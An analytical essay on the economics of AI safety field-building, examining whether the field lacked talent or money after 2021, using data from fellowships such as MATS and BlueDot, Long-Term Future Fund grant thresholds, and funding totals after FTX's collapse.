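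Rosenfeld's second worry was that the money would affect people's judgement. A first-year student interested in the movement could soon have a paid role running a group, free travel and invitations to conferences. He thought many people who received such money might feel an unspoken expectation to agree with the funder's views, and so might not look hard for mistakes in them. He had met several organisers who weren't convinced of longtermism but went where the money was. He had also heard people talk, perhaps jokingly, about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip. He thought these incentives were especially dangerous in longtermism, where the arguments are complicated and it takes a long time to find out whether a project worked.

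The second worry is directly relevant to whether recruitment brings in the scarce kind of person. Suppose a fellowship has 100 applicants, ten of whom are committed, meaning that they care about the problem for its own sake. If 80% of the committed applicants and 20% of the others pass its selection test, 26 people pass, eight of them committed. The organisers then offer a large stipend and foreign travel, and get 300 applicants, 15 of them committed. Now 69 people pass, but only 12 are committed. If the fellowship has 26 places and chooses at random among those who pass, it gets between four and five committed fellows on average instead of eight, even though more committed people applied. With 69 places it would get all 12, at a much higher cost.

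That result depends on invented numbers, and several replies to Rosenfeld suggested the real ones could be different. The movement's earlier reluctance to spend had put off one commenter, because it seemed to show that members didn't take their stated goals seriously. Someone who was hiring said that more candidates asked why such important work didn't pay far above the market rate than asked why the salary was so high. That evidence is more relevant to people choosing between jobs than to undergraduates at a retreat.

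Todd replied that frugality had been a hard-to-fake sign of altruism, and that the movement needed new ones, such as a willingness to try ambitious things that might fail. But he thought frugality also had drawbacks. A student group could lose new members because it didn't want to pay for a larger table at a fair. Frugality could also keep out people who had dependants, came from poor families or wanted an ordinary middle-class life.

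Other commenters disagreed about who was now going into community building. One thought the work had become comfortable and prestigious. They trusted the typical new organiser much less than the earlier ones, who had often given up money or security, but still thought the expansion was good overall. The director of Effective Altruism Germany answered that the work was difficult and paid less than he and his peers could earn elsewhere. Both were describing people they knew and had no data on the thousands who didn't comment.

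A smaller exchange shows how the belief in a talent shortage affected everyday decisions. One commenter described attending a party where the organisers wasted hundreds of pounds' worth of food. Another replied that it was worth paying so much to attract people who could work on longtermist projects that a few hundred pounds hardly mattered. The first answered that if recruits are that valuable, the organisers should have spent the money on recruiting them. The first commenter had the stronger argument, because a high value for recruits justifies spending that brings them in, and the uneaten food brought in nobody. The second commenter also doubted that the money had a good alternative use, but that is a claim about the funding overhang and would need separate evidence.

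Rosenfeld suggested that student groups publish rough estimates of the costs and benefits of their main programmes, and that funders make clear that grants didn't depend on agreeing with them. Zabel came to regret that too little of the discussion about Wytham Abbey had covered how the purchase would reflect on the wider movement. She still thought funders should rarely refuse an otherwise good grant because of appearances, since that kind of caution is hard to limit. But she didn't know whether Open Philanthropy would make the Wytham Abbey grant again, now that far less money was available than in November 2021.

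### What Coefficient Giving says now

Coefficient Giving's 2026 letter, by its chief executive, Alexander Berger, presents its early spending on people as a success. AI safety was so small when Coefficient Giving started that its grants went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres. Berger says these grants felt highly speculative at the time. He writes that a lack of talent and a lack of clarity about what to do both held the work back at first. A funder who doesn't know which work is most useful can't be sure which abilities are scarce.

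His main example is MATS, where, as he discloses, his wife now works. MATS is a favourable example. Kidd recalled on Haimes's podcast that many field-building projects started around the summer of 2022 and that MATS was one of the few that survived. He also said that everyone moved to the San Francisco Bay Area that summer and very few got jobs. Kidd's memory may be imperfect, and he has reason to be proud of his programme. But a fair account of the return on these grants must include the projects that closed, and a retrospective letter about how early bets compounded naturally gives more space to the successes.

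The organisation still pays to bring people into the field. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* invited applications for projects that help new people start working on these risks, including people from outside computer science. It also covered support for those already in the field, such as events where they could meet, and contributions to public discussion of advanced AI and its effects, good and bad. Treating all capacity-building spending as recruitment would therefore include some conferences for established researchers and some writing for the public.

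The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, has kept this programme and another for events and courses on effective altruism, global catastrophic risks and related subjects. The two replaced a 2021 call for outreach projects. Both were open in March 2026. That month, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) invited the university's scientists to apply to the AI programme, and the University of Washington advertised the other, which covers scholarships, internships, courses and retreats for people at any career stage.

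A separate fund supports career changes and movement building across several risks. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the fund has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million, only part of which concerns AI. Coefficient Giving justifies the fund by saying that relatively few people work full-time on preventing these catastrophes and that the work gets relatively little money. Its technical AI safety team likewise concluded in early 2025 that progress depended mainly on the supply of both funding and talent. In 2021, by contrast, Coefficient Giving's staff thought they had more money than good ways to spend it.

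## Did the training programmes supply the people who were missing?

MATS, one of the fellowships that donors expanded after 2021, reports that about 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and about 10% founded organisations in the field. Those are good results for a programme lasting a few months. But to judge whether MATS supplied people the field lacked, a funder also needs to know what counts as working on AI safety and what the alumni would have done otherwise.

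MATS described a 2024 alumni survey in detail. The survey covered only the first four programmes, up to summer 2023, so it can't be the whole basis for the 80%. Seventy-two alumni (46%) responded. Of those who responded, 49% said they were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% said they did alignment research independently. MATS didn't check these answers against a definition of its own.

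Only 46% of alumni answered the survey, so the reported 78% working on alignment could be far off. About 56 of the roughly 157 alumni said they worked on alignment. If none of the 85 who didn't reply worked on it, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. People who have left a field have less reason to answer its questionnaires, so the true share was probably below 78%.

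It is also hard to say whether independent researchers filled the gap. They have joined the field, but many live on short grants and no employer has hired them. In 2024, MATS followed up the 36 fellows who had stayed on for an extension of the programme. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but only 6% had jobs at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research, 22% were studying for doctorates and 17% hadn't found work by that December.

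A later survey of MATS alumni, from 2025, had 123 respondents, probably a little over a quarter of the total. MATS had about 446 alumni by early 2026 (The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*). According to an analysis for MATS, the most engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to answer, so the results are an upper bound.

### Other fellowships

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by checking 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships. He found that around 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and described himself as "eyeballing it". His sample leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have changed fields are probably less likely to list it. A third of the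 profiles were from MATS, so the match with MATS's own figure of 80% is weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the data make it unlikely that most fellows leave the field soon after their fellowships.

Clay also found that 139 of the 647 had done at least one other fellowship. Someone who does two fellowships and then gets a job counts as a success for both, so adding up the programmes' placements counts some people twice.

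Other programmes publish less. LASR Labs, a research programme in London, says in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, which trains people for AI policy work in Europe, put its figure at 70% (58 of 83 alumni) in an appeal for donations. BlueDot Impact says that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months of finishing a course, but doesn't say which roles it counts as impactful.

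### Would they have entered the field anyway?

All these figures describe what happened to participants. A programme's effect is the difference between that and what would have happened without it. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters looked for evidence of this effect at 17 programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or anyone else who didn't take part. Those that discussed their effect had simply asked their participants about it. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety, noted that these were small, hurried organisations whose staff generally had no training in evaluation.

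In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the programme. That figure combines two different answers, and someone who saw a one in five chance that the publication depended on MATS could fairly choose "possibly". 30% of alumni would have come without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters thought people that motivated were the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS might be measuring how well it chooses people rather than its effect on them.

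Motivated people still have to find a mentor, though. Kidd of MATS has argued that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for a grant, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that one of them answered an email. Some would succeed, but probably later. In reply to Thomas-Walters, he said MATS mainly aimed to get people into the field as fast as possible, so it chose the strongest applicants, even if some would have entered the field without it.

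BlueDot has made the most explicit attempt to separate the two effects. Of the 342 people it offered places on its 2022 alignment course, 18 were working on AI safety when they applied and 123 were by early 2024. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. BlueDot estimated that 20 wouldn't have entered without the course, and said the course had helped the other 85 find useful work sooner. At £440 per student, the course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 per newcomer and £7,500 for each of the 20.

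The second figure is far more useful, but it is still a guess. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and drew many people's attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have changed their plans anyway. Some of the 85 might have given up without the course. Many of the newcomers probably also went through later programmes, and the £7,500 doesn't include the cost of those.

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked people who already seemed promising what had influenced them, and 217 of the 242 people invited replied. According to Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, university groups accounted for 65 to 75% of the influence that respondents credited to local and student groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone for 40 to 55%. On average, respondents had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at age 20. Open Philanthropy ran a similar survey in 2023, with 329 respondents.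 Asya Bergal reports in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) that 60% named a programme or organisation funded by her team among the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 2% named MATS.

These surveys are better evidence for student groups and career advice than for fellowships, partly because of their dates. Rose thought most of the influences in the 2020 survey dated from 2015 to 2018, before MATS existed, and the later survey mainly covered 2020 to 2022, when MATS was small. The surveys also consist almost entirely of success stories. If ten promising researchers credit a student group, a funder doesn't know whether the group had 50 other members or 5,000. The funder behind the surveys chose whom to ask with help from advisers, some of whom worked at organisations the survey asked about, according to the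 EA Forum post on the 2020 survey's method. Bergal's team also asked people about programmes it had paid for, which may have reminded them of those programmes.

A single career can have several sponsors. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, told Bergal that it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". But someone had given him a book about AI risk in his first week at university, in 2015, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund had let him try safety research before he joined MATS. He also called the personal grants "super important". The book, the grant and the fellowship may each have been necessary, but if all three sponsors count him as one added person, their combined total will be too high.

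### Comparing fellows with those who just missed out

Thomas-Walters proposed a way to get better evidence. Most programmes score applicants and admit those above some cutoff. Applicants just above and just below it should be very similar, so if many more of those just above it are in the field 18 months later, the programme is probably the reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It would be cheap because the programmes already have the scores, and much of the information about people's later jobs is public.

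The method works better because the scores are imprecise. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who did best had initially seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The method also measures the effect on borderline applicants, the ones a programme would admit if it expanded. But each cohort has few people near the cutoff, so programmes would have to pool their data. Rejected applicants may also join another fellowship, which would make the programme that rejected them look less useful than it is.

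One commenter wanted MATS to go further and, for one round, choose at random among its best applicants. MATS replied that very powerful AI might be only a few years away, so every cohort counted and even slightly worse selection could do harm. That is a reasonable objection to randomising all the places, but a much weaker one to randomising only the last ten, where the selectors can hardly tell the applicants apart.

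Kidd also pointed out that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. Coefficient Giving's staff may therefore know much more than outsiders do, but other donors can't check their conclusions, and nobody else can use the findings to design a better programme.

### The cost of one more person

Suppose a fellowship costs $3 million and has 60 fellows, of whom 48 later work in the field. Its success rate is 80%, and each placement costs $62,500. But if half of the applicants who just missed out also end up in the field, then about 30 of the 60 fellows would probably have entered it anyway. In that case the programme has added about 18 people, at a cost of about $167,000 each.

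Even that assumes every newcomer fills a job that would otherwise have stayed empty. As Thomas-Walters points out, a placement enlarges the field only if the employer wouldn't have found someone equally good. If 12 of the 18 took posts that an equally good runner-up would have filled, the programme added six people, at $500,000 each. If the number of posts is fixed and suitable people are waiting for all of them, the net addition may be close to zero, even though all 48 alumni work on AI safety.

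| Fellows counted | Number | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| All who later work in the field | 48 | $62,500 |
| Those who wouldn't have entered otherwise | 18 | $167,000 |
| Those who also filled a post that would have stayed empty | 6 | $500,000 |
| Posts fixed, with good people waiting | Near 0 | No meaningful figure |

Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place can't establish whether a programme enlarged the field, and may wrongly suggest that it did. If a fellow gets a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have had, the comparison would show one more fellow and one fewer rejected applicant working in the field, although the field is no larger.

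The table omits some benefits. If the 30 fellows who would have entered the field anyway started six months earlier, the field gained 15 years of work, as much as three extra people who each stay for five years. Counting 21 additional people instead of 18 lowers the cost per additional person to about $143,000. A fellow may also be better at the job than the runner-up would have been, and the employer gains that difference.

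Founders are the best reason to doubt that the number of jobs is fixed, because new organisations create more of them. Besides Apollo, alumni in MATS's 2024 survey mentioned founding Timaeus, Cadenza Labs and PRISM Eval. The respondent from Timaeus thought something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. If 10% of alumni do found organisations, and donors or investors fund them, the jobs they create could easily matter more than the other 90%'s success in filling jobs.

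In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni said MATS had improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a résumé or a reference may only help one good candidate beat another, unless employers have been leaving posts empty because they can't tell who is good. Many employers seem to have had trouble telling, so a programme could fill posts by vouching for people, even if it taught them nothing.

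### Two thousand fellows a year

The number of fellows has become large for such a small field. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would graduate from technical research fellowships in 2026. Żurek, who reviewed what organisations had written about their hiring, also found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and that some of these still leave places unfilled. MATS is less selective, admitting 4 to 7%. Żurek's estimates rest partly on research she hadn't yet published, and she had been in the field for only about four months.

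Dewi Erwan of BlueDot Impact has estimated that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. If both estimates are roughly right, the fellowships produce almost as many graduates in one year as the field has workers. Some of those graduates already work in the field, and others are on their second or third fellowship. But the field would need to grow extremely fast to employ most of the rest.

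The field doesn't seem to be growing as fast as demand for training. Kidd writes in *AI safety undervalues founders* that applications for MATS fellowships are growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field is growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be nearly six times as many applications but only about twice as many researchers. Kidd concludes that the field needs more founders and training programmes, though he acknowledges a conflict of interest, since he runs a training programme himself. His numbers could equally support the view that the field needs more jobs for the people it has already trained.

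When fellowships reject 97% of their applicants and still have empty places, it suggests that the organisers think the applicants they rejected aren't good enough. That would be evidence of a shortage if the organisers could judge applicants well. But with thousands of applications and a small staff, they may be rejecting many people who would have done well.

### Which people the programmes trained

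In 2021, Todd mainly wanted research leaders, founders, managers and grantmakers. The fellowships have supplied some founders but have mostly trained junior researchers. In MATS's 2024 survey, 40% of respondents had no degree beyond a bachelor's, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate.

That would be less of a problem if employers could absorb them, but MATS itself interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise more juniors. Żurek's review also lists experienced operations staff, field-builders and grantmakers as in short supply. Thomas-Walters observes that if she is right, most fellowships are producing the kind of person the field is least likely to lack.

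This is partly because fellowships select for research ability. Someone who would make a good head of operations is unlikely to get in, and without a fellowship it is harder to learn the field or meet its employers. Żurek found that operations jobs can attract hundreds of applicants, hardly any of them suitable. Kidd said on Haimes's podcast that the easiest way to improve field-building would be to look for "amplifiers", people who can manage others and also understand the technical work. He has also written that AI safety researchers tend to get more status and pay than the people who build organisations, which gives a talented fellow little reason to become a manager.

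Security specialists are also in short supply. Żurek reports that nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, yet very few programmes teach them. Policy has more programmes. She counted 15 to 20 fellowships, which together probably produce graduates in the mid-hundreds each year. But policy employers seem to want experienced political operators and people who understand both the technology and the policy, and a three-month fellowship can't give someone ten years' experience in government. Żurek was less sure about policy than about any other area, because employers there publish so little.

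Some programmes are changing their focus. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, plans to adapt its training in 2026 to support careers other than research and policy. Some junior people will also become senior with time. Kidd was running MATS within about a year of his own fellowship there, and Hobbhahn went from MATS fellow to chief executive. Some 2022 fellows may therefore be managers in 2026. But most fellows will need longer than Kidd did, and they will only gain the experience they need if somebody employs them first.

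### Fellows who join AI companies

Funders also disagree with their critics about which jobs should count as successes. Many fellows go to companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where some work on safety and others on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni in his data, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. In MATS's 2024 survey, only one of the 72 respondents reported working on capabilities. Two more alumni later reported the same, and two of the three were working at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model.

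More recent figures are less favourable. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a commenter from MATS said that eight of its alumni worked in safety for every one in capabilities. The commenter still thought the programme did much more good than harm, because safety has far fewer people, so each one matters more. On this view, it would take between 10 and 100 new capabilities researchers to cancel out one new safety researcher.

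With eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, the programme does harm on balance only if one capabilities researcher undoes the work of more than eight safety researchers, which few people would claim. The stronger criticism comes from a commenter who worried that research which makes today's models more reliable could help companies build stronger models faster without making those stronger models safe. If that is true of the work of half the alumni in safety jobs, then out of every nine people, four help and five speed up the companies. The programme would then do harm if each of the five undid more than 80% of the work of one of the four.

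Another commenter went further and suggested counting the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of earlier efforts to draw people into the field, which would mean those efforts had probably done more harm than good. Bergal replied that anyone who counted those companies as a harm should also count the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophes as a benefit, and that without it the world would face the same risks with less preparation. She also thought new programmes could hardly speed up AI, because so many other people and so much other money were now going into it. That argument is persuasive when a programme adds one more engineer to a company that already has thousands. It matters less for alumni on safety teams, because people disagree about whether their work makes AI safer at all.

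## Did AI safety become short of money after 2022?

Benjamin Todd counted $46 billion as committed to effective altruism in 2021. More than a third of it was FTX wealth, which disappeared in November 2022. FTX's charitable foundation had given away $160 million by September 2022, according to a *Forbes* figure in *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, a collection of estimates from around the time of the collapse. The collection's author guessed that 50 to 80% of this, or $80 million to $128 million, had gone to longtermist causes.

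Dustin Moskovitz's fortune had also shrunk, because Meta's share price had fallen. That November, Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI risk, pandemics and the growth of effective altruism. It kept its existing commitments and continued funding core grantees where a gap would have seriously disrupted their work. It still accepted applications but mostly stopped evaluating them. It also invited former FTX grantees to apply, but warned that it would hold them to the same standard as everyone else and expected that standard to rise.

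### What happened to the total

Stephen McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023) adds up grants from funders' public databases, and he later extended the figures to the end of 2024. He mainly counted grants for research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI. His FTX figure stops in August 2022, because many grantees had to return money they received after that.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
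|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $73 million | $46 million | $64 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $7 million | $30 million | $13 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5 million | $4 million | $4 million |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | None | None |
| Total | $117 million | $80 million | $81 million |

An early version of the data gives about $91 million for 2021. So funding from these sources peaked in 2022, fell by almost a third in 2023 and stayed at that level in 2024. Most of the fall came from the loss of FTX. Open Philanthropy gave $27 million less in 2023 than in 2022, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $23 million more, so the three surviving funders' total fell only from $85 million to $80 million. Figures for single years are unreliable, because a database may record a five-year grant entirely in the year the funder made it.

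The table leaves out some newer sources. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation gave $10 million, and an OpenAI grant programme gave $9.9 million. McAleese's total for 2024, including these and several smaller sources, is $111 million.

The best figures for 2025 come from the funders themselves. Coefficient Giving reports $157 million for technical AI safety alone, more than McAleese's 2024 total for all funders combined. Longview directed over $60 million, more than twice its 2024 figure, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. These sums may overlap and don't use McAleese's definition, but they make it very likely that funding in 2025 was well above its 2022 peak.

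Meanwhile, the number of AI safety researchers was growing by 25% a year, according to Ryan Kidd of MATS, which would mean 56% more of them in 2024 than in 2022. For every $100 per researcher that the four funders gave in 2022, they would then have given about $44 in 2024, or $61 if FTX is left out of the 2022 figure. Many of the new researchers worked for AI companies and didn't need donations, so the real shortage was probably milder. But even if total funding had stayed flat, it would have felt like a shortage to the growing number of people applying for it.

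### A higher bar at the largest funder

Open Philanthropy ended its pause around the turn of the year. In January 2023, Holden Karnofsky described what replaced it in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Staff had ranked nearly all of its longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and divided the list into tiers. They then compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier with what they thought they could afford each year.

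Open Philanthropy decided to fund everything in the top four tiers, and to fund the fifth only under certain conditions, for example if a grant took little time to investigate. About 40% of the money from the previous 18 months would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky's best single estimate of the share that would meet the new bar was 55%, so nearly half the money had gone to grants that might not be funded again. He stressed that these weren't bad grants. The bar had risen because other funders had less money and there were more good projects. He expected total longtermist spending to stay flat or increase.

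Open Philanthropy wasn't running out of money in 2023, though an applicant turned down that year could reasonably say that the field was short of it. Karnofsky wanted to be able to roughly double spending before reaching the rate that would use up the capital in about 20 years. If the capital earns 5% a year after inflation, that rate is about 8% of the starting sum each year. He was therefore starting at around 4%, which would have let the capital keep growing. The plan made sense if good projects were about to multiply faster than the money, as he assumed they would for a few years. Anyone who thought the most important years for AI safety had already begun would have wanted a lower bar for grants.

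Applicants also had trouble telling where the bar was, since Open Philanthropy defined it by comparison with particular past grants and didn't publish the ranking. Someone who helped start new charities commented that this uncertainty made them more hesitant to start organisations that would need Open Philanthropy's support. Several grantees offered to have their tiers made public. Others worried that readers would take a tier as a judgement of a whole organisation, when staff had ranked only a particular grant.

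### Grants just below the bar

The Long-Term Future Fund published the most detailed evidence of a shortage. Its managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and approved it if the average was above a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and had reached 2.9 by August 2023. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* showed donors what their money would buy by describing invented applications, modelled on real ones, that the managers would fund at different budgets.

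In one of them, a gifted recent graduate with a master's degree in machine learning asks for $75,000 to spend nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher. The fund would probably pay for this if it raised $5 million for the next six months, but not if it raised $1 million. It would have paid at the old threshold of 2.5. By August the managers might have had to refuse, since 2.9 fell between the standards those two budgets allowed. The graduate is suitable and already has a supervisor, so only money is missing.

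A weaker application comes from someone with a doctorate in computer science. The fund has already paid this person to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results, and they now want $85,000 for a year to move into agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems. The managers expected to fund such a project only if they had about $7.5 million to spend over six months, which corresponds to the threshold of 2.0. Refusing this application would be much weaker evidence of a shortage of money, because a funder with plenty to spend could still doubt the applicant's prospects.

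Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, also described a common kind of applicant near the funding bar: a student or recent graduate of a leading university who wants six to twelve months' pay for a project that their mentor likes but the managers don't find compelling. Zhang thought that the typical applicant of this kind was just above the bar before November 2022 and a bit below it afterwards. The same person with the same proposal could therefore have been good enough in October but not in December. Anyone who counted "suitable people" from funders' decisions would have mistaken the change in budget for a fall in the supply of talent.

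These examples come from a fundraising appeal, and the managers warned that their scores were imprecise except near the threshold. But they also included projects they thought were weak, which a fund that only wanted to impress donors would have left out.

Later that August, EA Funds (2023) explained the size of the gap. The fund's managers wanted $6.2 million over six months, enough to give out $1 million a month and cover a total of $200,000 in running costs. They expected $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy had stopped giving the fund fixed grants and had agreed to add $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million. That match would add $1.4 million, bringing the expected income to $2.1 million and leaving the fund $4.1 million short.

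About $2 million more from individuals would have closed the gap. The first $1.05 million would have brought in the last $2.1 million of matching money, and the remaining $950,000 would have been unmatched.

Donors responded quickly. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the matching money, and Zhang wrote that it was no longer very short of funds for the period. The total was about half of the $6.2 million the managers had originally wanted. According to EA Funds, the match ran out in December because donors had claimed all of it. In November the Long-Term Future Fund published another fictionalised list, this time of promising applications it had recently turned down for lack of money. A year later, the fund's *The grant decision boundary* described a third set of close decisions, including a request for six months' pay to continue independent safety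 research. The emergency had passed within weeks, but more money would still have paid for projects near the funding threshold.

The training programmes had helped to create the gap. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, thought the next $1.3 million would pay for some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker. He said this was partly because many MATS fellows had applied for money to continue research they had begun in the programme, and their applications were urgent and unusually good. Lawrence Chan, who had assessed a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, far more than the fund could afford. Donors had paid to train researchers because they thought the field had too few, but some of those trained then couldn't get money to work.

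### Enough people for more organisations?

In September 2023, soon after founding Apollo Research, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the field needed more organisations because the existing ones couldn't grow fast enough to employ everybody who could contribute. Apollo was hiring at the time, and he estimated that many more candidates met a reasonable standard than it could hire. He thought the applicants from that round alone could have staffed a handful of new organisations.

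He guessed that there were between two and twenty times as many capable people as places for them. The low figure counted people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting work, and the high figure counted those who could do so within about six months, given decent mentoring. If organisations had 50 places to fill, his guess implied that 100 people were nearly ready and up to 900 more could be trained. With more money, organisations could have employed the extra 50 nearly ready people fairly soon. Employing the other 900 would also have required mentors, so the high figure is weak evidence that money was the main obstacle.

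Hobbhahn answered that mentors don't have to come first. Senior people all started as juniors, and some juniors already have management experience from elsewhere. Many capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they guided few newcomers. New organisations would give more people a chance to learn leadership. He also thought little would be lost if a new group failed, since its staff would have gained experience and could join another. He considered independent research a poor substitute because few people with families or established careers would accept the insecurity.

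He suggested giving promising groups of up to five people $100,000 to $300,000 per person for about a year. A full group would cost $500,000 to $1.5 million, so ten would cost $5 million to $15 million, or roughly 6 to 19% of the four funders' giving in 2023. The field as a whole could have afforded that, but a fund trying to raise $6.2 million for all its work could not.

Hobbhahn admitted that he was biased because he had just founded such an organisation, and he published no figures from the unfinished hiring round. But an employer saying that he is rejecting people he would like to hire is better evidence of a shortage of posts than the number of disappointed applicants. He was less certain about funding. He thought funders might well support new groups, and suspected that they were waiting for good proposals while potential founders, who had seen funding shrink, were waiting for encouragement.

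A senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy gave some support to that suspicion. Responding to talk of tight funding, they wrote that Open Philanthropy hoped to spend more on AI safety and would be excited to fund many things, including new organisations. But they added that someone who read this and tried to start one wouldn't necessarily find it easy to raise the money.

### Spending more to find rarer people

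A reader of McAleese's overview gave a different reason why money might be short. Most people who believed in a talent shortage thought that only very unusual people could make progress on alignment. If they were right, the reader argued, the field should spend far more on finding and training such people, and the programmes that did so might be held back by a lack of money. The reader gave two examples of this kind of search: top basketball teams look into almost anyone over seven feet tall, and the US government spent freely on exceptional mathematicians and physicists in the twentieth century.

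The same argument appeared in 2023 with a list of possible "megaprojects". They included a permanent basic income for everyone working only on alignment, a network of universities devoted to it, and a well-funded study of whether people can learn the habit of expecting a system to fail in ways its designers haven't considered. The list was speculative and included some ideas that few funders would support, such as genetic engineering. It gave no cost estimates and no evidence that the projects would produce the researchers.

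Still, the argument shows a weakness in asking what one more dollar would do. Suppose a worldwide search for talent costs $200 million, finds 50 researchers worth $10 million each, and achieves nothing with less than the full sum. The search would produce $500 million of value, but a donor who added $1 million to an empty budget would get nothing and conclude that the field lacked people and had no use for money. A funder who could pay for the whole search would conclude the opposite. But nobody knew whether there were such researchers to find, and anyone asking for the $200 million would have had to persuade a funder without a successful small trial.

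### When one funder supplies most of the money

Some of the best-known organisations had no trouble raising money in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, $6.9 million that April, and gave the Center for AI Safety $4 million. On this evidence, the shortage fell mainly on individuals, on new groups and on projects that Open Philanthropy didn't want to support.

One large funder can produce that pattern. For example, ten equally good organisations might each need $10 million. The large funder has $80 million and likes six of them. Smaller donors have $20 million and give it all to the other four.

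| | Six groups the large funder likes | Four it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed | $60 million | $40 million |
| Money available | $80 million | $20 million |
| Result | $20 million left over | $20 million short |

The donors together have exactly as much money as the field needs, yet four directors will say they are short of money. The other six may say, also truthfully, that they need people more. If the large funder gave $20 million more to the causes it already liked, the four groups would still be short. The smaller donors could end the shortage by finding another $20 million, or the large funder could end it by deciding to fund the four groups.

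Todd found something similar in late 2024 while recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and described it in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2025). Good Ventures, which provided more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety, had recently stopped supporting several kinds of work. These included many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds could be sentient, outreach to high schools, and organisations in the rationality community (people who try to improve how they reason), such as the one that runs the forum LessWrong. Foundations also can't legally contribute to political campaigns, and many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear to be under the influence of an American funder.

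Todd guessed that organisations in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated their funding bar was 1.5 to 3 times as high as that of others in the round he had worked on. A researcher worth three times her salary in donations to Good Ventures would then be worth only one to two times her salary to a group it wouldn't fund.

By then the funding shortage also affected larger or better-known groups. The Center for AI Safety wasn't receiving money from Open Philanthropy. METR hadn't received any recently either, although it had enough for the short term. Todd also suggested donating to Apollo, which had a budget in the millions but had received only $250,000 in the round. He thought donors could reasonably help MATS take more fellows too, though he expected each additional fellow to add less than the last.

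The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million but allocated over $19 million, which still didn't fill all the gaps Todd saw. His figures are one adviser's rough estimates, and an organisation may lack Open Philanthropy's support because its work is weak. But if Todd was roughly right, funders were rejecting projects at some organisations while accepting worse ones at others.

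### The renewed case for donors

Todd had argued for years that AI safety needed people more than money, so his advice to donors marked a change of emphasis. He argued that funding hadn't kept up with the field's growth since ChatGPT, and that donations could now do an unusual amount of good, though he still didn't say that an average donor was worth more than a good researcher. He thought small donors could find new organisations, individuals and urgent projects that Open Philanthropy was likely to miss, and pass the successful ones on to it.

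Others were again making the case for earning to give. *A case for donating to AI risk reduction*, written in late 2024 and addressed partly to people who worked in AI, recommended funding much the same gaps. It also recommended political campaigns, where the law limits how much each person can give, so 100 donors can give more in total than a single billionaire can. For most other gaps the case is simpler, since an engineer at an AI company who gives away $75,000 could pay for the graduate whom the Long-Term Future Fund might have had to refuse.

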